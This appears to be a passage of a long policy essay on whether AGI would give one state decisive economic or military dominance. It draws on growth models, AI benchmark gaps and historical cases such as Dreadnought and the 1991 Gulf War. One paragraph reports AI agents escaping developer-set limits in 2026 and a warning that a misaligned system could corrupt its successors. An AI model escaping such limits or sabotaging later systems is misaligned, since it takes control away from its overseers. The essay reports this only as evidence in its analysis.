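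Surveys are a particular weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, says METR's own research shows that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from Anthropic that point upwards but measure different things. The number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not mean proportionally more progress. When Anthropic compared its AI's research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the models of 2025. Models also beat people on optimisation problems that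 take 8 to 40 hours but do badly at complex debugging.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The estimate therefore cannot show whether progress sped up beyond that point.

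Ord sees a deeper problem with the horizon, which behaves somewhat like the average time between failures and can become infinite without any great increase in ability. Raising a system's success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example, cuts its failures from one in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, so a gain of less than one percentage point looks like a tenfold improvement. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or at original work.

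The strength of the feedback can change, so even an accurate measurement today would be limited evidence about the future. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are too weak and the models too crude to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but it would directly test whether one can replace the other.

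The military value of a lead also depends on which capabilities accelerate. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow areas in the near term than in all areas at once. A state could then be far ahead in writing software but only slightly ahead in planning a military campaign.

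### How far apart are the leaders now?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models by their scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The best Chinese models were Alibaba's at 1,449 and DeepSeek's at 1,424. Under the Elo formula used to rate chess players, the 54-point gap between the top American and top Chinese models means voters would prefer the American one about 58 percent of the time.

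Stanford HAI also compares closed models, which only their developers can run or rent out, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to use. The best closed model was 3.3 percent ahead in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. If these are percentages of Arena scores, 3.3 percent is roughly 50 points. The percentage means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. The gap widened, but the comparison starts when open models had nearly caught up.

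These gaps are small, but they are weak evidence of who is ahead in automating AI research. Voters choose the answer they like, and a model that writes pleasant answers is not necessarily good at designing experiments. Public rankings also leave out models that a company uses only internally, where a feedback loop would appear first. Laboratories have also released new models since March.

Converting a gap in scores into months also requires an assumption about how fast the best scores rise. A 54-point gap is about six and a half months if they rise by 100 points a year, but just over three if they rise by 200. Two analysts who agree on the scores can thus differ by a factor of two on how long the lead is.

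AI companies' leads over one another have not been very stable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary, describes Anthropic's especially strong lead in AI agents that write code, the kind of AI most likely to speed up AI research. Within a couple of months, many users thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Claude Opus 4.7. This is only one case, and Anthropic had already announced the stronger Mythos by then, but the lead does not look self-reinforcing.

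### Copying, theft and chips

A follower can copy discoveries as well as make its own, which the simple model leaves out. It can read published research, which speeds up progress for everyone, or hire people who know the leader's methods. It can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Distillation works only on models that the follower can send questions to, so it does more to close the gap between products on sale than between the laboratories' best internal systems.

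A follower could steal those internal systems too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Suppose, again with *f* = 2, that the follower steals the leader's model after nine months and then stays one month behind. After 0.95 years, the leader would be 2.7 times as capable as the follower, compared with 11 times without the theft. The theft removes most of the lead, but the remaining lead still grows. To keep up, the follower would have to keep stealing at ever shorter intervals.

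The follower would also need enough chips to run and improve what it stole. Export controls on chips affect its pace, *k*, more than its starting point. Suppose both countries start out equal, but the controls hold the follower's *k* to 0.8 while the leader's is 1. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's never exceeds 1.56 if *f* = 1/2, grows by 22 percent a year indefinitely if *f* = 1, and grows without limit if *f* = 2. A lasting difference in compute can therefore produce a widening lead even if AI contributes only modestly to its own progress. The 0.8 is only illustrative, and the real effect would depend on how many chips the follower could smuggle, rent abroad or make at home.

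Publication, theft and export controls also affect one another. A leader that kept its methods secret and its best models off the market would be harder to copy, but its researchers would learn less from others and it would earn less money to spend on chips.

### Who would hold the lead?

The model treats the leader as a single actor, but private companies own the leading American AI systems. Four of them were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. The United States could keep its lead over China even if the top American company changed every few months, provided its armed forces could use whichever system was best. The government would have to buy that access or force the companies to provide it. It might also need to stop them from selling the same capability abroad.

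Domestic politics can also slow the leader. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together. The Next Web reports that the company thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads.

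A government also cannot assume that the companies fully control their systems. In 2026, AI agents escaped the limits that their developers had set. These escapes are good evidence that such limits can fail, but weaker evidence for the extinction camp's prediction, because an agent that breaks a rule during a task is very different from one that takes its maker's lead for itself. However, an intelligence explosion would leave less time to find and correct such failures, and Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

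Better control would probably slow a developer down. Ord mentions monitoring, speed limits and enforced pauses as possible safeguards, and each would lengthen the rounds of improvement that make a lead grow. If a developer with a six-month lead spent six months on these safeguards, an equally fast rival that skipped them would catch up.

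## Would AGI give one country a decisive economic lead?

A country that led in AI might also become much richer than its rivals and could then spend more on its armed forces. If its economy were ten times the size of a rival's, it could outspend that rival on every kind of weapon and would not need a breakthrough weapon. Such a lead would require faster growth than any rich country has ever had. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out, despite the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and the computer. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year for the world economy.

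### Why growth might explode

Economists often describe an economy's output *Y* with a formula such as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, because there are no extra people to work with the new machines. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output, but a country cannot order more adults from a factory. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, it could. It would invest part of its output in artificial workers and the machines they use, and the extra output would pay for the next round.

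How fast this goes depends on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that growth would exceed 30 percent a year, even with no new technology, if the hardware and electricity to replace one worker cost less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the country invests. At 20 percent, a normal share for a Western country, the limit is about $15,000. That is also their estimate of the actual cost at 2023 prices, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. But nobody knows how much computation a brain does. If it does ten times as much as they assumed, the cost is $150,000 and the country would have to invest its whole output. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots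 and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

Artificial workers could also do research, which would raise *A*. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling labour, capital and research together would then multiply output by about 2.5. Each doubling would take less time than the one before, as in an intelligence explosion, but this feedback depends on mines, factories and power stations.

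### The arithmetic of a growing gap

Suppose two economies start out equal and the follower grows at 5 percent a year. The table shows how long the leader would take to become twice and ten times as large. The last column is what the leader's machines would have to produce. It uses a formula from Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, for an economy in which machines do all the work:

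growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation.

| Leader's growth | Twice as large | Ten times as large | Yearly output per dollar of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 50 years | $0.36 |
| 18% | 6 years | 20 years | $0.50 |
| 30% | 3 years | 11 years | $0.71 |
| 100% | 1 year | under 4 years | $1.96 |

The 18 percent row comes from a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the country invests 56 percent of its output and a tenth of its machines wear out each year. The other rows keep those two assumptions. The United States produces roughly 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, with people doing much of the work. Even at that scenario's rate of investment, growth of 30 percent would require machines that produce nearly twice as much per dollar without human help. At 100 percent, the machines, including the power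 stations and robot factories, would have to produce output equal to their own value in about six months.

The table also assumes that the follower stays at 5 percent growth. For a tenfold gap at 30 percent growth, it would have to go without the new technology for 11 years. Latham-Proença studies what happens when a follower gets the same boost to growth after a delay. The gap widens until the follower has also received the full boost. If the boost takes 15 years to build up to 16 percentage points and the delay is ten years, the gap widens for 25 years, and the early adopter ends up almost five times as rich as it would have been with the delay. He had developing countries in mind, and the research he draws on finds delays of six to eight years for recent technologies. If a country such as China were only two years behind, the same formula would give a gap of 38 percent.

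### What could hold growth back

Most economists expect far less than 30 percent, mainly because some tasks may resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. A construction company with perfect architectural software still needs someone to rewire the building. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *c* of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

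(1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75.

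So much depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists have trouble measuring. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these describe how easily firms replace people with machines, which is a different quantity.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their present job. Under that assumption, if AI took over 90 percent of tasks and σ were 0.5, output would rise tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold increase from the same numbers because they let all the displaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tenth of tasks. Some displaced programmers could learn to rewire buildings, but that would take years, so over any short period the increase would probably be closer to tenfold.

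In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the coming decades, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the past pattern of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and its history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a 2026 blog post, accepts much of their framework but expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

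Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the best-known model on the optimistic side. It assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task and that AI can replace workers without robots. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. If investors are cautious and displaced workers never find new jobs, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. But with its standard settings, the model predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest announced projects, was for $500 billion. Investors may have been far too timid, as Potlogea and Ho partly believe, or investors may know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

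Energy could limit growth. If an economy grew at 30 percent a year while using energy 5 percent more efficiently each year, it would still need more than eight times as much energy after a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu fairly complain that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth they would allow, but that doesn't show that the limits are high. Construction time could also slow growth. Latham-Proença guesses that AI research and software businesses could change within a few years, but that factories, power, transport and regulation would take roughly another decade.

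Governments could also slow growth, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth. Limits on demand may be harder to overcome. As machine-made goods become cheap, people may spend more of their income on care, teaching and live performance, which they want from other people. In Latham-Proença's calculator, growth peaks at 18 percent if machines take over all human tasks, 12 percent if they take over three quarters and under 8 percent if they take over half.

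### What has happened so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the next decade or so differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel, who get 0.7 after changing some of his inputs. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points and Epoch AI's 30. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the sceptics' argument that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and that most evidence of savings comes from the easy ones. Much of the gap between 0.1 and 30 comes from disagreement about what kind of AI will exist. The low estimates mostly concern AI like today's, so they are weak evidence against large gains from AGI.

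In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, almost a quarter of firms already using AI said they made at least moderate use of AI agents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that only one in five had mature rules for governing them. The survey left out firms that do not use AI, so the share of all firms making such use of agents must be lower. Pruet and colleagues estimate that one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, but they concede that nobody has yet turned AI's output into a qualitative change in national power. They compare AI to electricity, which factory owners at first used only to replace their central steam engine.

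Even a large boost to growth might not give the United States a lead over China. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the United States and 5.3 percent in China. RAND estimates that AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If only the United States got that boost, it would grow at 5.7 percent, barely faster than China grew without the boost.

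### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at what would happen if growth did explode. If the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, the larger of two economies grows faster and widens its lead, even when both have the same technology. Suppose two trading blocs produce 60 and 40 units of output. Under Forethought's equation, by the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has grown two and a half times, to 100.

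Trade makes it harder for a single country to gain a decisive lead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

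The leader would then have to limit trade with everyone else, but no country can make advanced chips on its own. Forethought imagines that a break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. It thinks a government might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, though a government facing an election during the slump might not.

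Forethought is more persuaded by the objection that followers can copy the leader. To get the most value from its AI, an American company would rent it to a factory in Germany that already has workers and machines. The AI would teach those workers to build better robots in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making very profitable deals. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

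One commenter on the essay replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country far enough into an intelligence explosion would advance too fast for them to help rivals catch up. This is plausible for trade secrets but less so for robots sold abroad, which a rival's own AI could take apart and study. The commenter also assumes that other countries would neither attack the leader nor blockade it.

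### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. It raises national productivity only after those industries have changed how they work, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. Jackson describes Ding's view as being that once a country has developed advanced AI, it must begin the much longer process of adopting it.

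For example, suppose AI makes any business that adopts it 50 percent more productive. If a fifth of businesses adopt it in the country that invented it and three fifths do in a rival country, output rises by 10 percent in the inventing country and 30 percent in the rival. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse reduce what each country gains, so a country that adopts AI later but has fewer disasters could end up ahead.

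AGI might not fit this pattern. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to get the most from electric motors, but an AGI that could do any office job could learn a company's existing methods and plan the changes itself. The skilled engineers that Ding's argument relies on would then be less scarce. The argument still applies to physical work, where someone has to build and install the machines, and to any business whose owners or regulators won't let AI take over.

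The thesis does not clearly favor either the United States or China. The best American models are ahead of China's, though the gap in public rankings is small. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. Private American investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. China's advantages are in electricity and manufacturing. In 2024 it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installed more than eight times as many industrial robots. It also accounts for over a quarter of world manufacturing, compared with about a sixth for the United States.

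If the weak-link argument is right, China may be in a better position than one would expect from rankings of AI models. If AI makes cognitive work abundant, factories and electricity become the scarce inputs, and China has more of both. But the number of artificial workers a country can run depends on its chips, so export controls could matter more to China's economy after AGI than they do now. How far the United States could get ahead would depend on whether it could build factories and power stations faster than China could obtain chips and copy models.

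### From wealth to military power

A richer country can buy more weapons, but a poorer one can make up part of the difference by spending a larger share of its income. If the richer country's economy is twice as large and it spends 3 percent on its forces, the poorer country can match it by spending 6 percent. If the richer country's economy is ten times as large, the poorer country would have to spend 30 percent, which few governments could sustain in peacetime.

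Armed forces also change more slowly than budgets, because most of their equipment is years old. Suppose each country starts with weapons worth 20 years of current military spending and raises its military budget in line with its economy. If the leader's economy grows 30 percent a year and the rival's grows 5 percent, the leader's economy is 1.9 times as large as the rival's after three years, but its stock of weapons is only 8 percent larger. After 11 years, its economy is ten times as large and its stock of weapons is 2.7 times as large. This calculation ignores scrapped equipment and improvements in quality. If new weapons made the old ones useless, the leader's advantage would appear much sooner, but it would come from the quality of its weapons rather than from its wealth.

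Computing power might be quicker to redirect than shipyards. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing capacity to a national purpose once it decided to. They point out that a country with many scattered data centres might do worse in a crisis than a country with fewer data centres that worked closely with its armed forces. Redirecting computing power quickly would still not give the leader more ships or trained crews.

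Even a much stronger military may not be able to make another country obey. The attacker has to cross an ocean or occupy territory, while the defender may need only to inflict more losses than the attacker will accept, and the defender usually cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons make this easier for a poor country. A rich country could threaten to cut off trade instead, but this would work only if the target still depended on that trade. If the leader had got ahead by refusing to trade with its rivals, they would already have learned to do without trading with it.

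## What did earlier technologies do to the balance of power?

No state has AGI yet, but several have held large technological leads over their rivals. Four cases are especially useful for judging the claim: the industrial weapons Europeans used to conquer much of Africa and Asia, the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and the 1991 war against Iraq.

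### Industrial weapons and colonial conquest

In 1790, Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third, according to CNAS (2021), an American research organisation. By 1900, Europe produced 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. European armies turned this lead into one-sided victories. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats killed roughly 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men.

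Some of the most important inventions were not weapons. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick's account of how steamships and quinine extended Europe's military reach. Steamships carried troops inland along rivers, and quinine protected them from malaria.

CNAS reports that Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land by 1914, but they took only part of it with industrial weapons. The figure must include much of the Americas, which Europeans had conquered long before, and Britain took most of India with largely Indian soldiers and without machine guns or steam gunboats.

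Europe's technological lead lasted for most of a century. A few countries caught up sooner by buying or copying what the Europeans had. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan adopted European industry and military organisation and defeated Russia in 1905. Most colonies became independent only after 1945. Few had caught up technologically by then, but ruling them had become too costly for European states weakened by two world wars. A big enough lead could therefore win territory for generations, but only against countries with almost no modern industry in these cases. The United States and China, the likely rivals in AI, are both industrialised.

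### HMS Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in December 1906, had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of political scientist Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the new design helped Germany gain on Britain after a short period of inferiority, because Germany did not have a large old fleet to replace.

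Germany's first dreadnought entered service in 1909, about three years after Britain's. That year Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told his colleagues that Britain needed eight more. Without them, he warned, Britain might have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13 by 1911, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. Britain ordered the eight and kept building, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16. The invention had given Britain a lead of only about three years, and its money and shipyards kept it ahead after that.

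If Britain had waited to build an all-big-gun battleship, Japan or the United States would probably have made its fleet obsolete anyway. Both had arrived at the idea before Britain, as the naval analyst Robert Farley points out in an argument discussed in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The United States could face a similar problem with AGI. It has the world's most expensive conventional forces, so it would lose more than any other country if AGI produced weapons that made those forces useless, even if it had the weapons first.

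### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other state had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. But the American stockpile was small, with about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft could deliver them. The United States could have destroyed cities with this force, but probably could not have defeated a country as large as the Soviet Union quickly.

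The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet Union attacked Japan in the same week. It was much less useful in negotiations. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviet government easier to deal with, but his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded almost nothing in London in September 1945. The next year Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and by then governments loyal to Moscow ruled most of Eastern Europe.

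In June 1948 Stalin blocked the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949.

Soviet forces in Europe were much larger than Western ones, and fear of the bomb may still have discouraged Stalin from using them or from shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin. It is hard to be sure, because he may never have wanted a war. The United States never used its monopoly as ruthlessly as it could have. These four years are therefore good evidence that a cautious state gets limited diplomatic value from a new weapon, but much weaker evidence about what a state willing to attack could gain.

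Spies helped to end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, gave Moscow details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The Soviet Union tested that bomb in 1949, though American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The stolen design was useful only because the Soviet Union also had a huge industrial programme to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

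### What decided the Gulf War?

Proponents most often cite the 1991 Gulf War. The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January, and the ground war then took only four days, according to Jamieson's official history, *The Victor* (2015). In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) gives 240 coalition deaths among 795,000 troops. The higher count probably includes accidents. On either count, about one coalition soldier in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its very successful 1967 war.

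Biddle reports that the most accurate published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and that most forecasts were more than ten times too high. So experts can badly underestimate a military advantage, which is a reason not to trust sceptical predictions about AGI too much.

But Biddle argues that technology alone did not produce this result. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks that lacked the thermal sights that let newer American tanks see through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, a practice enemy with simulated Soviet-made T-72 tanks, like many of Iraq's, almost always beat American units with the newest tanks. Unlike the Iraqi army, the practice enemy made few mistakes.

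His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis fought back, returning fire and later counterattacking. But they had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop American shells. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force, and many crews seem to have left their vehicles to shelter from what they thought was an air raid.

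The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army built a detailed computer simulation of the battle and fought it again under different conditions.

| American forces | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
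| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis avoided both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi ones, instead of 86. American losses also rose steeply when the Iraqis made the same mistakes but the Americans had less advanced technology. Technology and skill therefore multiplied each other's effects. Better weapons made each Iraqi mistake far more damaging, but their effect depended on the Iraqis making mistakes and on crews skilled enough to exploit them.

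A simulation of one battle in a flat desert can't prove this for war in general, and Biddle admits that skill is difficult to measure. Still, his argument explains why old tanks did well in 1991 and new ones do badly in training. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's comparison shows how much a lead of 20 to 30 years helps against an army that makes Iraq's mistakes. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how many of those mistakes it would make.

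Proponents could answer that AGI would improve skill as well as weapons, by training crews, planning attacks and spotting enemy mistakes. By Biddle's argument, AGI would then be more dangerous to badly run armies. A well-run army would have some protection from simple measures that do not require AGI, such as digging in tanks and posting reliable lookouts. But this protection would fail if new sensors could find the dug-in tanks and new weapons could reach them.

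### Wars that stronger states did not win

The 1991 victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* describes twelve years of American difficulty with Iraq afterwards, until the 2003 invasion made the problem worse. Nobody ended the American military lead during those years by copying American capabilities. Later opponents mostly avoided fighting the United States the way Iraq had.

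Other powerful states have failed as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. France lost Algeria after eight years of war, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after nine. In each war the stronger side won most of the battles, but it cared less about the outcome than its opponents did and was unwilling to use all the force it had. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a lack of military capacity does not explain why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. He also doubts that AGI could persuade a population to accept such a government. People who suspected that friendly messages were AGI propaganda might resist even harder.

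Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. He concludes that even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win everyday disputes, which fits the experience of the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

These failures are strong evidence against the idea that AGI would let one state govern others as it liked. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI would let a state destroy a rival's armed forces, because the United States defeated Iraq's regular army in about three weeks in 2003. It struggled when it tried to run the country, which dominance in Pimpale's sense does not require.

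### Who benefits from a new military technology?

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains why the inventor of a new way of fighting does not always gain the most from it. Who gains depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs keep poorer countries out. If major reorganisation is needed, the leading power is often hurt most, because its senior officers owe their careers to the old way of fighting.

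Horowitz's (2018) *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the example of the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918, but its navy was the world's best at using battleships and saw aircraft mainly as a way to direct their guns. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, made the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Similarly, in the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly.

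Strategic Studies Quarterly's review gives further examples. Carriers are expensive and require a lot of reorganisation, so most navies have preferred to counter them with submarines and missiles. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires great changes in how a group operates. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did.

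Horowitz considered two possibilities for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. If military AI closely resembles commercial AI, it should spread quickly, as railways did, and the first user will not stay ahead for long. If it depends on secret military research or on computing power that few can afford, the leader will keep its advantage longer. In 2018 he expected a finished system to need far less computing power than its training had required. Pruet and colleagues note that newer models can solve harder problems when given more computing power to reason with, so a country that copied a model but had less computing power might still get less out of it.

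AGI could help an armed force reorganise by working out what it should change. But the Royal Navy also had officers with status to lose, and they would still have had reasons to resist a better plan. Horowitz gives an American example, the X-47B, a drone that could land on carriers by itself but that the armed forces declined to fund for production. A government that feared defeat might overrule such resistance, as governments often do in wartime.

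### Why are modern weapons hard to copy?

Germany needed only about three years to copy *Dreadnought*, but today's weapons may take longer to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that growing complexity has made weapons much harder for rivals to imitate. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, whereas the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

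Much of the knowledge needed to prevent these faults is tacit, meaning engineers learn it from long practice and may never write it down. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explains that stolen designs may be incomplete or out of date, and may leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. China had worked on advanced fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its best engines were still exploding in ground tests.

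Since 2019, China has put large numbers of J-20 stealth fighters into service with engines of its own, so imitation was possible but slow. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22 that it was meant to match. Even if the two aircraft are equally good, which outsiders cannot easily judge, that delay is four times as long as Germany's in matching *Dreadnought*.

Farley objects that *Dreadnought* was easy to copy because it mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth aircraft needed new research. Gilli and Gilli reply in The Diplomat that the ship was the most complex weapon of its day, that its turbines, steel and gun controls were all fairly new, and that the F-22 also built on earlier stealth aircraft. Farley's broader objection, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), is that governments need treaties to limit the spread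 of some weapons because the technology alone is not enough of a barrier. A country can also respond to an expensive weapon without copying it. Gady notes that an anti-ship missile may cost about a million dollars, while the newest American carrier cost more than $13 billion.

For AGI, the argument about complexity implies that military leads would last longer but also be harder to gain quickly. If engineers need years of practice to build advanced weapons, the leading state will also need that practice before it can build new kinds. If AGI can replace the practice, a rival could catch up much faster once it has its own AGI. The military lead would then last as long as the lead in AI, plus the time the rival needs to build the weapons and learn to use them.

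### What if AGI speeds up all invention?

Proponents can reply that battleships and bombs are not fair comparisons for AGI, because AGI would speed up the invention of every kind of weapon at once. Pruet and colleagues do not commit to this prediction, but they imagine a case in which AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030. By 2040, navies would face sensors they had not expected until the next century.

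The Industrial Revolution is a better comparison for AGI than *Dreadnought*, which gave Britain only a three-year advantage, because industrialization improved weapons, transport, medicine and production together. It gave Europe power over much of the world, but it did not let Britain, the first industrial country, dominate the rest of Europe. Although Britain started decades ahead, both Germany and the United States made more steel by 1900.

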